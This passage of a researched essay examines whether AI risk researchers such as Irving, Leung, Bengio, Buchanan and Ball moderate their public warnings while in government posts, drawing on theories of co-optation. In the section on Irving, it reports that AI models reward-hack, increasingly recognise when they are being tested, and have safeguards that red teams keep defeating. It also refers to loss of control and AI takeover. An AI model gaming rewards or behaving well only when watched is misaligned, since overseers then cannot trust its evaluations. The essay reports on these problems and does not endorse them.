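Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had taken a government job "this year", for the first time in ten years of working on AI. The year was almost certainly 2024, because the post predates the institute's renaming in February 2025. The post began as a Twitter thread, so he evidently continued to post under his own name as an official.

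An undated profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, describes him after eight years in industry. He considers alignment solvable, but thinks progress is slow enough that people might build extremely powerful AI before they know how to control it. He also said that the companies could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they wanted to. The criticism is mild, but his institute depends on those companies for access to their models.

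On 1 March 2026, The Cognitive Revolution released *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview by its host, Nathan Labenz. In his introduction, Labenz wrote that Irving was optimistic about eventually solving the main problems, but painted "a genuinely alarming picture" of the present. The words are Labenz's, so they are better evidence of Irving's arguments than of his tone.

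In this account, Irving thinks most of the bad behaviour that researchers had seen in AI models over the previous 18 months came from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Nobody has solved this problem in theory or in practice. Models are also getting better at telling when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The institute's red team, which tries to break through models' safeguards, was finding this harder but had never failed.

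Irving also doubted that current safety techniques would become highly reliable, partly because they might all fail at once for the same reason. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer uses three safeguards that each stop 90% of dangerous actions. If the safeguards fail independently, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

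Christiano's September 2026 warning that most people could die was based partly on the same problem. Labenz's summary lists loss of control among the dangers the institute tests for, but does not conclude that most people could die. Irving also argued that nobody should be very confident about how AI will turn out, which counts against confident predictions of disaster as well as reassurance.

Neither the profile nor the summary gives Irving's probability of catastrophe or his opinion on slowing development. He may have given either in the full interview or on social media, so he should not be recorded as having avoided the questions. As an official, he has said in public that safety research is lagging, that safeguards could fail together and that his own team keeps defeating them. These remarks are less dramatic than the extinction statement he signed but much more specific, and it is hard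 to call them a retreat from it.

### Jade Leung's published work and government posts

Leung worked in policy from early in her career. Before joining OpenAI, she helped found GovAI, an AI governance research group then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's page on her features two 2023 papers she co-wrote, *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. *Frontier AI Regulation* has the phrase "emerging risks to public safety" in its subtitle. Its summary begins with AI's "tremendous benefits for humanity" and then turns to society's need to manage the accompanying risks.

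Jade Leung joined the taskforce in October 2023, was chief technology officer by about May 2024, and became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* presented the job as helping Britain to "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", and linked it to economic growth.

The announcement reads very differently from the extinction statement Leung had signed two years earlier. It is much closer to the paper on regulation, which also put benefits before risks, although "impacts" is blander than "risks". Because the government wrote the announcement, it shows how ministers wanted to present an adviser on AI, but it is weak evidence of what Leung believed or told them in private.

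The announcements of her appointments are weak evidence of her own views, and her name on a report is not much better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists her and Irving among its many contributors, but the list does not show whether either of them wrote or approved a particular sentence. No public remark in her own words from her time in office has come to light, but she may well have given talks or interviews, so the gap should not count as evidence that she went quiet.

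Leung's change of roles in September 2026, which the Cabinet Office attributed to "personal circumstances", does not supply the missing evidence either. The announcement includes tributes from Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the AI minister but no comment from Leung, and it does not specify whether her new government posts are part-time.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that she moved to Stanford in protest or to speak more freely. She is still a government adviser, so what she says there will not yet show how she speaks after leaving government.

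### From "Safety" to "Security"

Irving and Leung were both at the institute when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These all involve people misusing AI, unlike loss of control, which can happen even when everyone using a system means well.

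Staff at the AI Security Institute kept writing about loss of control after it took its new name, which suggests they didn't treat the name as an instruction to drop the subject. In a March 2025 post, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, they named the possibility of "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" alongside deliberate misuse, and wrote that the gap between what AI could do and the available protections was growing fast.

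The research plan that followed in May also kept the subject. Alignment and control was one of its three main areas, according to a summary by the trade association techUK (2025). In the plan itself, *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute's staff called themselves the world's largest government team working on AI "safety and security" research, keeping the old word, "safety", alongside the new one.

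Ministers used vaguer language. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the institute studied cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The last phrase could include an AI that escapes human control, but most listeners would probably think of a drone or a driverless car. A researcher comparing only ministers' statements might conclude that the institute had almost stopped studying loss of control.

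The emphasis on security had also existed from the beginning, long before the new name. Hogarth, the chair, had publicly feared the destruction of the human race, but he began his first progress report with cyber and biological threats, 17 months before Kyle's announcement. His first advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By the middle of 2026, the AI Security Institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer.

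None of this rules out a smaller effect. A subject can stay in a research plan but get fewer staff, less money or fewer publications. Checking for this would mean classifying the institute's papers and grants from before and after February 2025 by subject, and allowing for the time between starting a project and publishing it. Work on loss of control might also have grown because the models became more capable, which would hide any discouraging effect of the new name.

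The term "loss of control" is fairly mild, and a reader who doesn't know the argument could take it to mean a technical fault. But Hogarth had already used similarly technical language in his first progress report, so such language predates the new name.

### How each appointee's position changed

As far as these statements show, none of the four has publicly said the risk is smaller than they once thought, so the table records no change of mind. A gap in the record counts as unknown, not as evidence that someone became quieter.

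| Appointee | Government service | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Unpaid chair from June 2023; current status unclear | Softening on extinction and on slowing the race; no quieting in his first year | Strong for 2023, limited for early 2024, none after about May 2024 |
| David Krueger | Research role at the taskforce, from about September 2023 to early 2024 | No lasting moderation; his demands became stronger after he left | Moderate for the period after service, weak for his time in office |
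| Geoffrey Irving | Joined UK AISI, almost certainly in 2024; chief scientist | No change in his concern about control; position on slowing down unknown | Moderate on control, though partly second-hand |
| Jade Leung | Joined October 2023; Prime Minister's adviser from August 2025 to September 2026; still an adviser | Unknown | Too little in her own words to judge |

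## Do outside advisers and former officials speak more freely?

David Krueger began campaigning against superintelligence after he left the British taskforce, but one case cannot show whether people generally speak more freely after leaving government. Three other people's records provide more evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs a scientific report for governments but works for none of them. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, and Dean Ball, who drafted much of President Trump's AI strategy, have both left the White House. Neither had campaigned about extinction, so their records show how holding office affects what people say even when they have no earlier warnings to distance themselves from.

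A government post can restrain what people say through its rules and through closeness to power. An adviser who wants the president's staff to keep listening has reason to be tactful even where no rule requires it. Both restraints usually begin when someone takes the post, but most speaking rules lapse when an official leaves, while loyalty to old colleagues and the hope of another job can last for years. A sudden change of tone on leaving therefore suggests that the rules were the restraint, while a gradual change suggests that it was closeness to power.

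### Bengio's report and Bengio's opinions

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. The countries that met at Bletchley that November then asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, and he became its chair. They can't have expected him to be neutral, and the terms of the job didn't require him to be.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) endorses no policy or regulatory approach, and the panel of government nominees that advises the chair gives only technical feedback. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in a summary on Bengio's website, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In effect, governments agreed not to control the report's findings in exchange for the experts not recommending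 policy in it.

The report is restrained even about loss of control, its most frightening subject. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts "possible loss of control" under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Despite that headline, the report presents evidence and does not recommend solutions. The previous edition, of January 2025, defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It noted that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

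In October 2025, between those two editions, Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The report leaves readers to decide how much to worry about losing control of AI, but in signing the statement Bengio backed outlawing the systems most likely to cause it. Someone who compared the 2023 pause letter only with the 2026 report would conclude that he had softened a great deal, whereas the October statement suggests that he now wanted more than the letter's six-month pause.

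Bengio can switch between his roles as the report's chair and as an AI researcher within one conversation. In an interview about the 2026 report, he said its evidence put the ball "in the hands of the policymakers". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* then states that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the chair. This kind of disclaimer works better for Bengio than it would for an adviser at CAISI, because readers already know him as a scientist with his own opinions.

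A government that dislikes Bengio's appeals may trust his report less, so he has a reason to hold back a little even when he speaks in his own name, and outsiders can't measure how much he does. But he is also a professor and directs the science at LawZero, a non-profit, so losing his role as the report's chair would not end his career.

Independence of that kind can't be the whole explanation, because Ian Hogarth, an outside chair with a career elsewhere, had it too and still stopped calling for a slowdown within months. Hogarth ran a team inside one government and reported to its Prime Minister, whereas Bengio summarises evidence for some 30 governments, which have no shared policy on a pause for him to contradict. The difference suggests that working closely with a particular government restrains people more than holding an official title does. This is only weak evidence, since it comes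 from two men who may simply differ in temperament.

### Buchanan and the subject he set aside

Buchanan was a Georgetown professor before he joined the Biden White House in 2021. He was special adviser on AI from June 2023 to January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). His academic work dealt with computing power and national security, and he brought both interests into office.

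Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) transcribes a long podcast interview that Buchanan gave a year into the job. The host, Tammy Haddad, asked how he handled "doomsdayers" who say that AI will end the world, and named Elon Musk. Buchanan answered that Musk had come to the White House for a good conversation about risks and benefits. He added that Musk ran an AI company himself and that all such companies needed to develop the technology safely, but he didn't say whether the doomsdayers were right.

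Some of his other answers show where he thought the limits were. Asked about former OpenAI employees who had accused the company of chasing "shiny new products", he said he probably shouldn't comment on criticism of American companies. Asked which company was best at labelling AI-generated content, he said "the White House lawyer on my shoulder" was telling him to stay away from the question. He was franker about the government's weaknesses, saying it had no legal authority to make companies publish where their training data came from and that he was sure no company told the government everything.

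Another interview from Buchanan's time in office came closer to the subject of extinction. Geopolitics Decanted described its episode *All Things AI* as explaining why "Terminator AIs" were not coming to kill listeners but evil people using AI might. The show wrote that summary, so it can't establish what Buchanan thought. If the summary is accurate, he emphasised misuse by people over the independent behaviour of machines, as Hogarth had done in Britain.

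In December 2024, with 42 days left in office, he explained a presidential memorandum on AI and national security at an event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He ranked AI with nuclear weapons and space flight, but described the newest general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion". He thus avoided discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), then the most consequential forecast in the field.

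Buchanan avoided the subject of AGI in office, but within three months of leaving he was seeking out people to discuss it with. In March 2025 he was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein said that Buchanan was among the people who had contacted him, and that Buchanan believed AGI, or something like it, was right on the horizon. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and was trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously.

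*The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him as saying that Biden's team had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office. If he remembered this correctly, he already expected AGI when he declined to discuss it in December, so he was withholding a belief. That is harder to show for almost anyone else discussed here.

Buchanan may have held back on AGI in December for reasons other than the speaking rules. He wanted a hostile incoming administration to keep his policies, and Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. He told the audience several times that the Biden administration's approach was non-regulatory and that its ideas were not particularly partisan. Talking about AGI would have made that case harder to make. AI had also advanced by March, after OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek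 had shown new models that reason through problems step by step. Klein had been hearing from many people who felt the same urgency, and most of them had not recently left the White House.

Buchanan's opinions on China, by contrast, hardly changed. Before joining the government, he had written that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. In office, he defended the export controls that kept advanced chips from China. In June 2025, five months after leaving, he told Legal Tech News that there were military and intelligence uses of AI he wanted the United States to have before China did, "full stop". In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he was still proud of having put the controls in place before most people noticed AI. An official who agrees with government policy can say the same thing before, during and after service, so restraint shows only where his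 beliefs differ from the policy or where the government has no position yet.

After leaving, he again spoke candidly about how soon powerful AI might come. He never became a campaigner about extinction, and there is no sign that he had wanted to be one. He may still not have been free to discuss everything. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* named him as an adviser to Anthropic, which would give him a new reason to be careful about AI companies just after he had lost the old one. The Anthropic role cannot explain what he said to Klein in March, because Klein introduced him then as someone unconnected to any AI laboratory.

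### Ball's four months in the White House

Ball wrote in unusual detail about losing and regaining a public voice. When he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025, he had published 75 essays on AI policy in 16 months in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In Hyperdimensional's *Take Off*, he told subscribers that he could no longer publish regularly because of the new role, and warned them not to read his old essays as signs of the administration's policy. He left on 11 August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. At his old rate, he would have published about 19 more essays in those four months.

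Ball's main public statements from that time were therefore the government's. He was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan from the start, under orders from President Trump to find a way for America to achieve "dominance" in AI. The White House published the plan that July under the title *Winning the Race*. Other agencies had to approve the text, so it shows what Ball could persuade them to accept and only partly what he would have written alone.

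A month after leaving, Ball described the restrictions in an essay for Hyperdimensional. New staff learned in an ethics briefing on their first day that they had to fill in a three-page form before attending any event. Outsiders treated a junior aide's casual remark as the position of "The White House", so a staffer was no longer quite a person but "a symbol". Ball concluded that nobody in public service is wholly "a free man", especially where he had worked. In an exit interview, a Lawfare host had told him that he would be "a free man" by the time the episode came out.

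His office also counted as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so a political opponent could request what he wrote on official devices. Agencies can withhold some internal advice, but an American official who warns about extinction in a memo instead of a newspaper can't be certain that the memo will stay private.

Ball's workload alone would have kept most writers from publishing. In the first days he might have had 20 or 30 minutes to think about a request, such as clearing a diplomat's speech or advising a department how to spend $27 million. By the end of the first month he had five minutes at most. He wrote that the job stopped him from publishing regularly, but he may have meant a rule, a lack of time or both.

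On his last day he said he had no policy disagreement with the administration, and praised his colleagues. But in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, he explained that he had missed writing for the public and wanted to work "independently and in the open". He also doubted that he was the best person to carry out the plan, and he and his wife were expecting their first child. Giving up his public voice was a sacrifice even though he agreed with the government, and it was one reason he left after four months.

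Ball became more critical of the administration in 2026. Early that year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Ringer's *American Democracy As We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) paraphrased him as calling the decision something close to a tyrannical attack on private property. In June he criticised the administration's order on testing advanced models. According to a summary by SmarterX, he argued that a scheme officials called voluntary had become a compulsory approval system, and that no company could tell what it had to do to pass. He wanted government-certified independent auditors to check each company against its own published safety rules.

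The actions Ball attacked came months after he left office, so his attacks show that he could now criticise the administration, not that he had wanted to in 2025. They are still good evidence that he was speaking his mind, because he was criticising the people most likely to offer him another job. Buchanan, by contrast, lost little by urging a rival party's government to prepare for AGI.

Ball became most critical in the months when he was publishing less, so a count of his essays would not show the change. By June 2026 he was publishing two or three posts a month, about half as many as before he entered government. He was also writing a book, and presumably had a baby at home.

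### A new employer

Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team on AI policy. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would not need approval from anyone at the company before publishing his newsletter, his posts on X or his book, and that he would have refused the job otherwise. He made exceptions for matters such as lawsuits and confidential product plans.

In the same post he wrote that he had always tried to match the tone of his public communication to his role. Longtime Washington insiders had told him he was unusually frank for a White House staffer, but he said he communicated in a "markedly distinct" way once he returned to a think tank, and would now have to find the right tone for OpenAI. He was admitting that he had softened his language in government without having changed his mind. His account also shows that other employers can have this effect, and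 that a person can choose milder words even when no rule or lawyer requires it.

Ball did not need advance approval for his public statements, but they still had consequences. Thirteen days after he started at OpenAI, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" in an argument about American companies' use of Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, asked whether Ball wanted rules that would benefit his new employer. Ball explained that he had been predicting a policy, not recommending it. The insult would have affected mainly Ball if he had worked at a think tank, but Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny.

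He still spoke publicly. In August he launched a company blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), under a notice that the views were his and not OpenAI's. In September, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026) quoted him rejecting the race metaphor in the title of the plan he had drafted 14 months earlier. He may have disliked the title all along, changed his mind, or found that a different view suited a company under pressure to slow down. We can't tell which from the quotation, because he had changed employers twice by then.

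### What a return to strong language would show

A former official who goes back to the stronger language she used before taking the post was probably holding back in office, but one who stays mild could have several reasons for doing so.

| Why a former official might stay mild | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Continuing secrecy duties | She gives firm opinions but no evidence from her time in office |
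| Hope of returning | She criticises the other party freely and spares her own |
| A new employer | She is blunt except where the employer has an interest |
| A change of mind | She gives a lower estimate of the risk, or reasons for preferring another policy |
| Mildness from the start | Her statements from well before the appointment are just as mild |

Silence after leaving office is weaker evidence than a return to strong language, as an invented example shows. Suppose an official went quiet in office, and an observer thinks it equally likely that she was holding back or had changed her mind. Suppose also that 70% of people who were holding back return to their old language within a year of leaving, while 10% of those who had changed their minds do so, perhaps because of an alarming new event.

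If she returns to strong language, the chance that she had been holding back rises from 50% to 87.5% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1)). If she doesn't, it falls to 25% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9)). Suppose instead that she has joined an AI company, and only 30% of people who had been holding back speak up from a job like that. Her silence would then lower the chance only to about 44% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9)), so the observer would learn very little from it. A return to strong language would still raise the chance to 75%.

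Many people leave government for the companies they used to deal with. Elizabeth Kelly, the former director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in March 2025, and The Daily Beast listed several other former Biden officials there. If they say little about extinction, the reason could be Anthropic, their old duties or their own opinions, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

Even a clear return to strong language after leaving office doesn't prove that the formal rules caused the earlier restraint. Leaving also frees up time, ends the need to defend a minister and removes the risk that reporters will mistake an opinion for policy. Better evidence of the rules' effect would be a remark that a press office refused to clear and the official made soon after leaving, or a draft she wrote in office and later published unchanged. Neither Buchanan nor Ball has described anything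 like this.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI risk researchers speak more freely after leaving government. Paul Christiano and Jade Leung were both still government advisers in September 2026, so the only case is Krueger, whose job as a campaigner calls for strong language anyway.

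## What is the case that government posts co-opt researchers?

The argument that governments moderate their critics by giving them posts is much older than AI. A sociologist, a former White House aide and an economist worked out most of it between 1949 and 1970. Campaigners for a pause in AI development have since made similar charges against AI safety researchers, though usually over their ties to companies. David Krueger's case counts against the argument, because he demanded more after leaving the British taskforce than he had before joining it. Its proponents can reply that he stayed only six months.

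### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

In its standard meaning, co-optation is bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave this definition in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, control floods and develop a poor region.

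In what the sociologist Philip Selznick called formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders visible positions because it needs the public to accept its authority. The outsiders share responsibility for its decisions but gain little power over them. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives real power to a group that is strong enough to damage it.

Selznick's main example of co-optation was informal. The TVA ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which were allied with a lobby of better-off farmers. This won it powerful local supporters, but the TVA then took on their priorities. It worked against other federal agencies that served poorer farmers, and gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

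Later research partly supports Selznick. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, which analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations, found that an organisation's partners can push it towards serving its more advantaged clients. *New Organizational Leadership*, on international bodies that bring in private groups, credits Selznick with first showing that leadership can pass to the groups an organisation co-opts. *Power Plays*, a historical re-examination of his book on the TVA, attributes the agency's early development to political conflict and "ruthless domination", which suggests a rougher process than absorption.

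An AI risk researcher who enters government brings expertise and a reputation but, unlike the farmers Selznick studied, has no lobby behind her. Her position therefore looks more like formal co-optation, in which she takes a share of the blame and gets little of the power. The AI companies are closer to Selznick's farmers, because both institutes need their voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models. If his account carries over, critics should worry at least as much about the companies' influence on the institutes as about the institutes' influence on their researchers.

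### Thomson's "effectiveness" trap

Selznick explained why an organisation takes in its critics, but said less about why they then keep quiet. James C. Thomson saw critics go quiet while he worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War.

Thomson thought an official's most valuable asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made powerful people listen to him. An official who objected too often would lose it. He therefore gave way on today's issue so that he could be effective on a later one, then gave way again for the same reason when the later one arrived. Thomson called this a trap because it kept officials from speaking out inside government and from resigning in protest and taking their case to the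 public. Even rich and famous officials, whose place in history was secure, stayed silent to keep their connection with power.

Thomson also described the "domestication of dissenters", in which colleagues made a doubter feel at home. George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues periodically asked him to state his objections, which let him feel that he had fought for what was right and let them feel that they had given him a fair hearing, but the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

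The government also used officials who doubted the war to deal with its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had long experience of Indochina and shared these doubts, spent about three-quarters of his time on public relations, answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. His superiors valued him for this work because he agreed with some of the visitors' doubts. Thomson met with the Women's Strike for Peace and had orders to keep such visitors away from busy policymakers. When he had to produce a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

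Thomson was describing his own colleagues in one disastrous war, and could not compare them with a government whose doubters had all resigned in public protest. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His doubters also opposed their government's main policy, whereas the institutes hired most of their AI risk researchers to study the danger they had warned about. His account applies most closely to a researcher who wants a pause in AI development but works for ministers who do not.

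### Hirschman on staying to prevent the worst

The economist Albert Hirschman used Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book about what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). He argued that voice works better when a credible threat of exit backs it.

The official dissenter has given up the threat to resign. His colleagues let him object on the understanding that he remains a member of the team, so they can predict his objections and discount them in advance. On this account, Ball was weak even though he spoke often, because everyone knew he wouldn't resign.

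Hirschman also saw that danger can strengthen the case for staying. If an organisation is about to do something terrible, a member who disagrees may feel she has to stay to prevent the worst. That feeling grows as the organisation deteriorates, and leaving becomes harder the longer she puts it off. He allowed, with some irony, that the world might need a few spineless officials in governments able to destroy it, so that someone sensible would still be inside when the crisis came, though he thought there were already more than enough of them.

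This argument applies well to AI because an official who thinks people could lose control of it within three years has a stronger reason to protect her access to decision-makers than one who expects that in thirty. She could therefore say less in public as she becomes more alarmed.

### Why each silence seems sensible

A researcher who takes a government post gains access to officials, secret information and unreleased models. She comes to value this access, partly because she took the job to get it. Public dissent threatens it, since ministers may stop consulting her and companies may share less with her institute. Staying silent on any one occasion seems minor compared with losing that access, so she leaves a word out of a speech or turns down an interview, and tells herself that she will speak when it matters more. The government can point out that a well-known critic works for it, and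 the public may assume that she would object if anything were badly wrong.

An invented example shows where the reasoning for waiting can fail. Suppose an official believes that speaking out now has a 10% chance of changing a policy, that speaking out in a later crisis would have a 30% chance, and that there is a 50% chance of such a crisis while she is still in her post. She can speak out only once, because doing so would end her access. If she is certain to speak out in the crisis, waiting gives her a 15% chance of success (0.5 × 0.3), which is better than 10%. If there is only a 50% chance that she would speak out then, waiting gives her 7.5%, and speaking now is better.

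Waiting makes sense here only if she is more than two-thirds likely to speak when the crisis comes. But she overestimates this probability. In the crisis, her access will seem more valuable than ever, and she may want to save it for a larger crisis later. She may also lose the job before then, as Collin Burns did within days.

The public can lose access to a researcher's views even if she never deceives herself. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, a reader of the forum LessWrong wrote that they often wondered what he thought about a new idea and didn't know whose posts to read instead. The closest substitute they could think of was Geoffrey Irving, who posted much less and was also working for a government.

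### The charge of lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who campaign against the race to build more powerful AI, accused much of the AI safety community of saying less than it believed. *Lying is cowardice not strategy* described researchers, investors and politicians whom the two had met and who privately thought it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI. These people considered a stop infeasible and worried that asking for one would damage their credibility on smaller measures. So they avoided outright falsehoods but were "tactical" in what they said.

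Leahy and Alfour called it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, because the effect is the same as that of a false statement. When the purpose was to win influence, they called it lying for personal gain. They also thought it was self-defeating. Whenever they asked for a halt, people told them that most safety researchers disagreed, and each researcher who stayed silent made this answer more convincing.

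By this definition, an official who says "serious risks" while privately expecting extinction may be lying even when a rule prevents her from saying more, depending on what her listeners know. Listeners who know that officials can't call for a halt will conclude little when she doesn't, but others may conclude that she sees no need for one.

Leahy and Gabe called Christiano "the loudest silence". He had already given high probabilities of disaster in public, so they were objecting that he had not demanded a stop. A commenter, evidently Christiano, denied ever hiding his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of scaling more slowly. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk.

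Christiano did not join the US institute until April 2024, so if he was holding back in October 2023, he had started before he took that job. He was already an unpaid adviser to the British taskforce, but the post attacking him criticized his support for responsible scaling policies and did not mention the taskforce.

Other commenters objected that the accusation attributed beliefs to people who didn't hold them. One thought that well-designed scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%. Someone who believes that can decline to call for a halt without hiding anything. Another, who worked at Christiano's research centre, argued that people should not accuse others of bad faith without very strong evidence, because such accusations make discussion almost impossible. Leahy and Gabe relied mainly on private conversations with people they did not name, so readers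 could not check how many had admitted to concealing their views.

The same discussion includes an example of a critic's presence benefiting people outside the institution. Control AI, a campaign group, had hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover. His caption read "Government AI adviser". Some readers saw this as an attack on him, and others as an ordinary use of a credible source. Either way, the campaigners were using his government title to make the warning sound more authoritative.

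### Soares's case for courage

Leahy and Alfour mainly argued that strategic silence is wrong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues that it also doesn't work. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought this could begin in as little as three years.

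If politicians are already more frightened than their advisers sound, the advisers gain nothing by holding back in public. Soares adds that mild proposals can arouse suspicion. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. The final bill would have required little more than annual safety reports from companies, and it failed anyway. He thinks politicians took it for an attempt to protect established companies, because annual reports seemed too weak a demand from people who expected everyone to die.

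A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it might have passed if it had been slightly weaker. Soares admits that each of them could fit the evidence to what they already believed, so it did not help decide between their views.

Soares's other evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. This shows that some national security professionals will listen to a blunt warning, but Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask, and most elected officials declined to comment. Soares also had no government access to lose. Several members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it in public, which suggests that politicians fall into Thomson's trap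 too.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how common the problem was. One admitted they had sometimes been more cautious than they now wished, largely because the prevailing advice around them was to be careful. Another didn't know anyone who spoke timidly to elected officials for the reasons Soares gave. The first reader's account is useful because it describes softening that didn't require a government post.

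### Pause campaigners and the companies

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, blames AI companies more than the government. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that she felt betrayed when people she knew from effective altruism let the AI industry charm and intimidate them. A commenter in the same thread wrote that policy professionals were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, and that if they never expressed an opinion before gaining power, nobody would listen to them once they had it.

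The commenter's point adds usefully to Thomson's account. Thomson's officials saved their influence for later, but an official who has never said anything controversial may have no such influence to save. The commenter offered only personal impressions and invited insiders to correct them.

Elmore has mostly aimed her criticism at people who work for AI companies or socialise with their staff. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that she posted the single word "Sellout" when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to parties together and dating each other. Such friendships could make people milder critics even without a job offer, and researchers would bring that mildness with them into government.

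She applies the charge very widely. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the host lists Yudkowsky among the people she accused of selling out, although few people have warned about AI more loudly. An accusation that covers both him and a company employee can't measure how much someone has moderated.

### The resignation from Constellation

Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board led one researcher to give up membership of Constellation, the research centre for AI safety. The researcher, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, explained the decision in a LessWrong comment in September 2026. They wrote that AGI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety, and that the most important lesson of the past decade was how this had happened and what would have prevented it. They also wrote that past ties to OpenAI had led researchers,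 including Christiano and themselves, to behave with little integrity.

The writer thought the remedy had to begin with discussing the companies honestly, and took Christiano's new association as a commitment not to. Christiano had more influence on Constellation's strategy than anyone else, so the writer decided to leave.

The comment is an accusation about ties to companies. Christiano had already worked for the US government for more than two years, but the comment doesn't give his public service as a reason for resigning, so it isn't evidence that a government had co-opted him. Its admission of past misconduct has some value as evidence, since people seldom volunteer that an employer made them less honest, but it concerns OpenAI.

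Early evidence goes against the prediction about Christiano's future honesty. His statement on joining the board criticised the whole industry's handling of the risk, including OpenAI's. A harder test will come if OpenAI makes a specific decision he thinks is reckless, because criticising a whole industry is safer than criticising a colleague's decision.

### Which records fit

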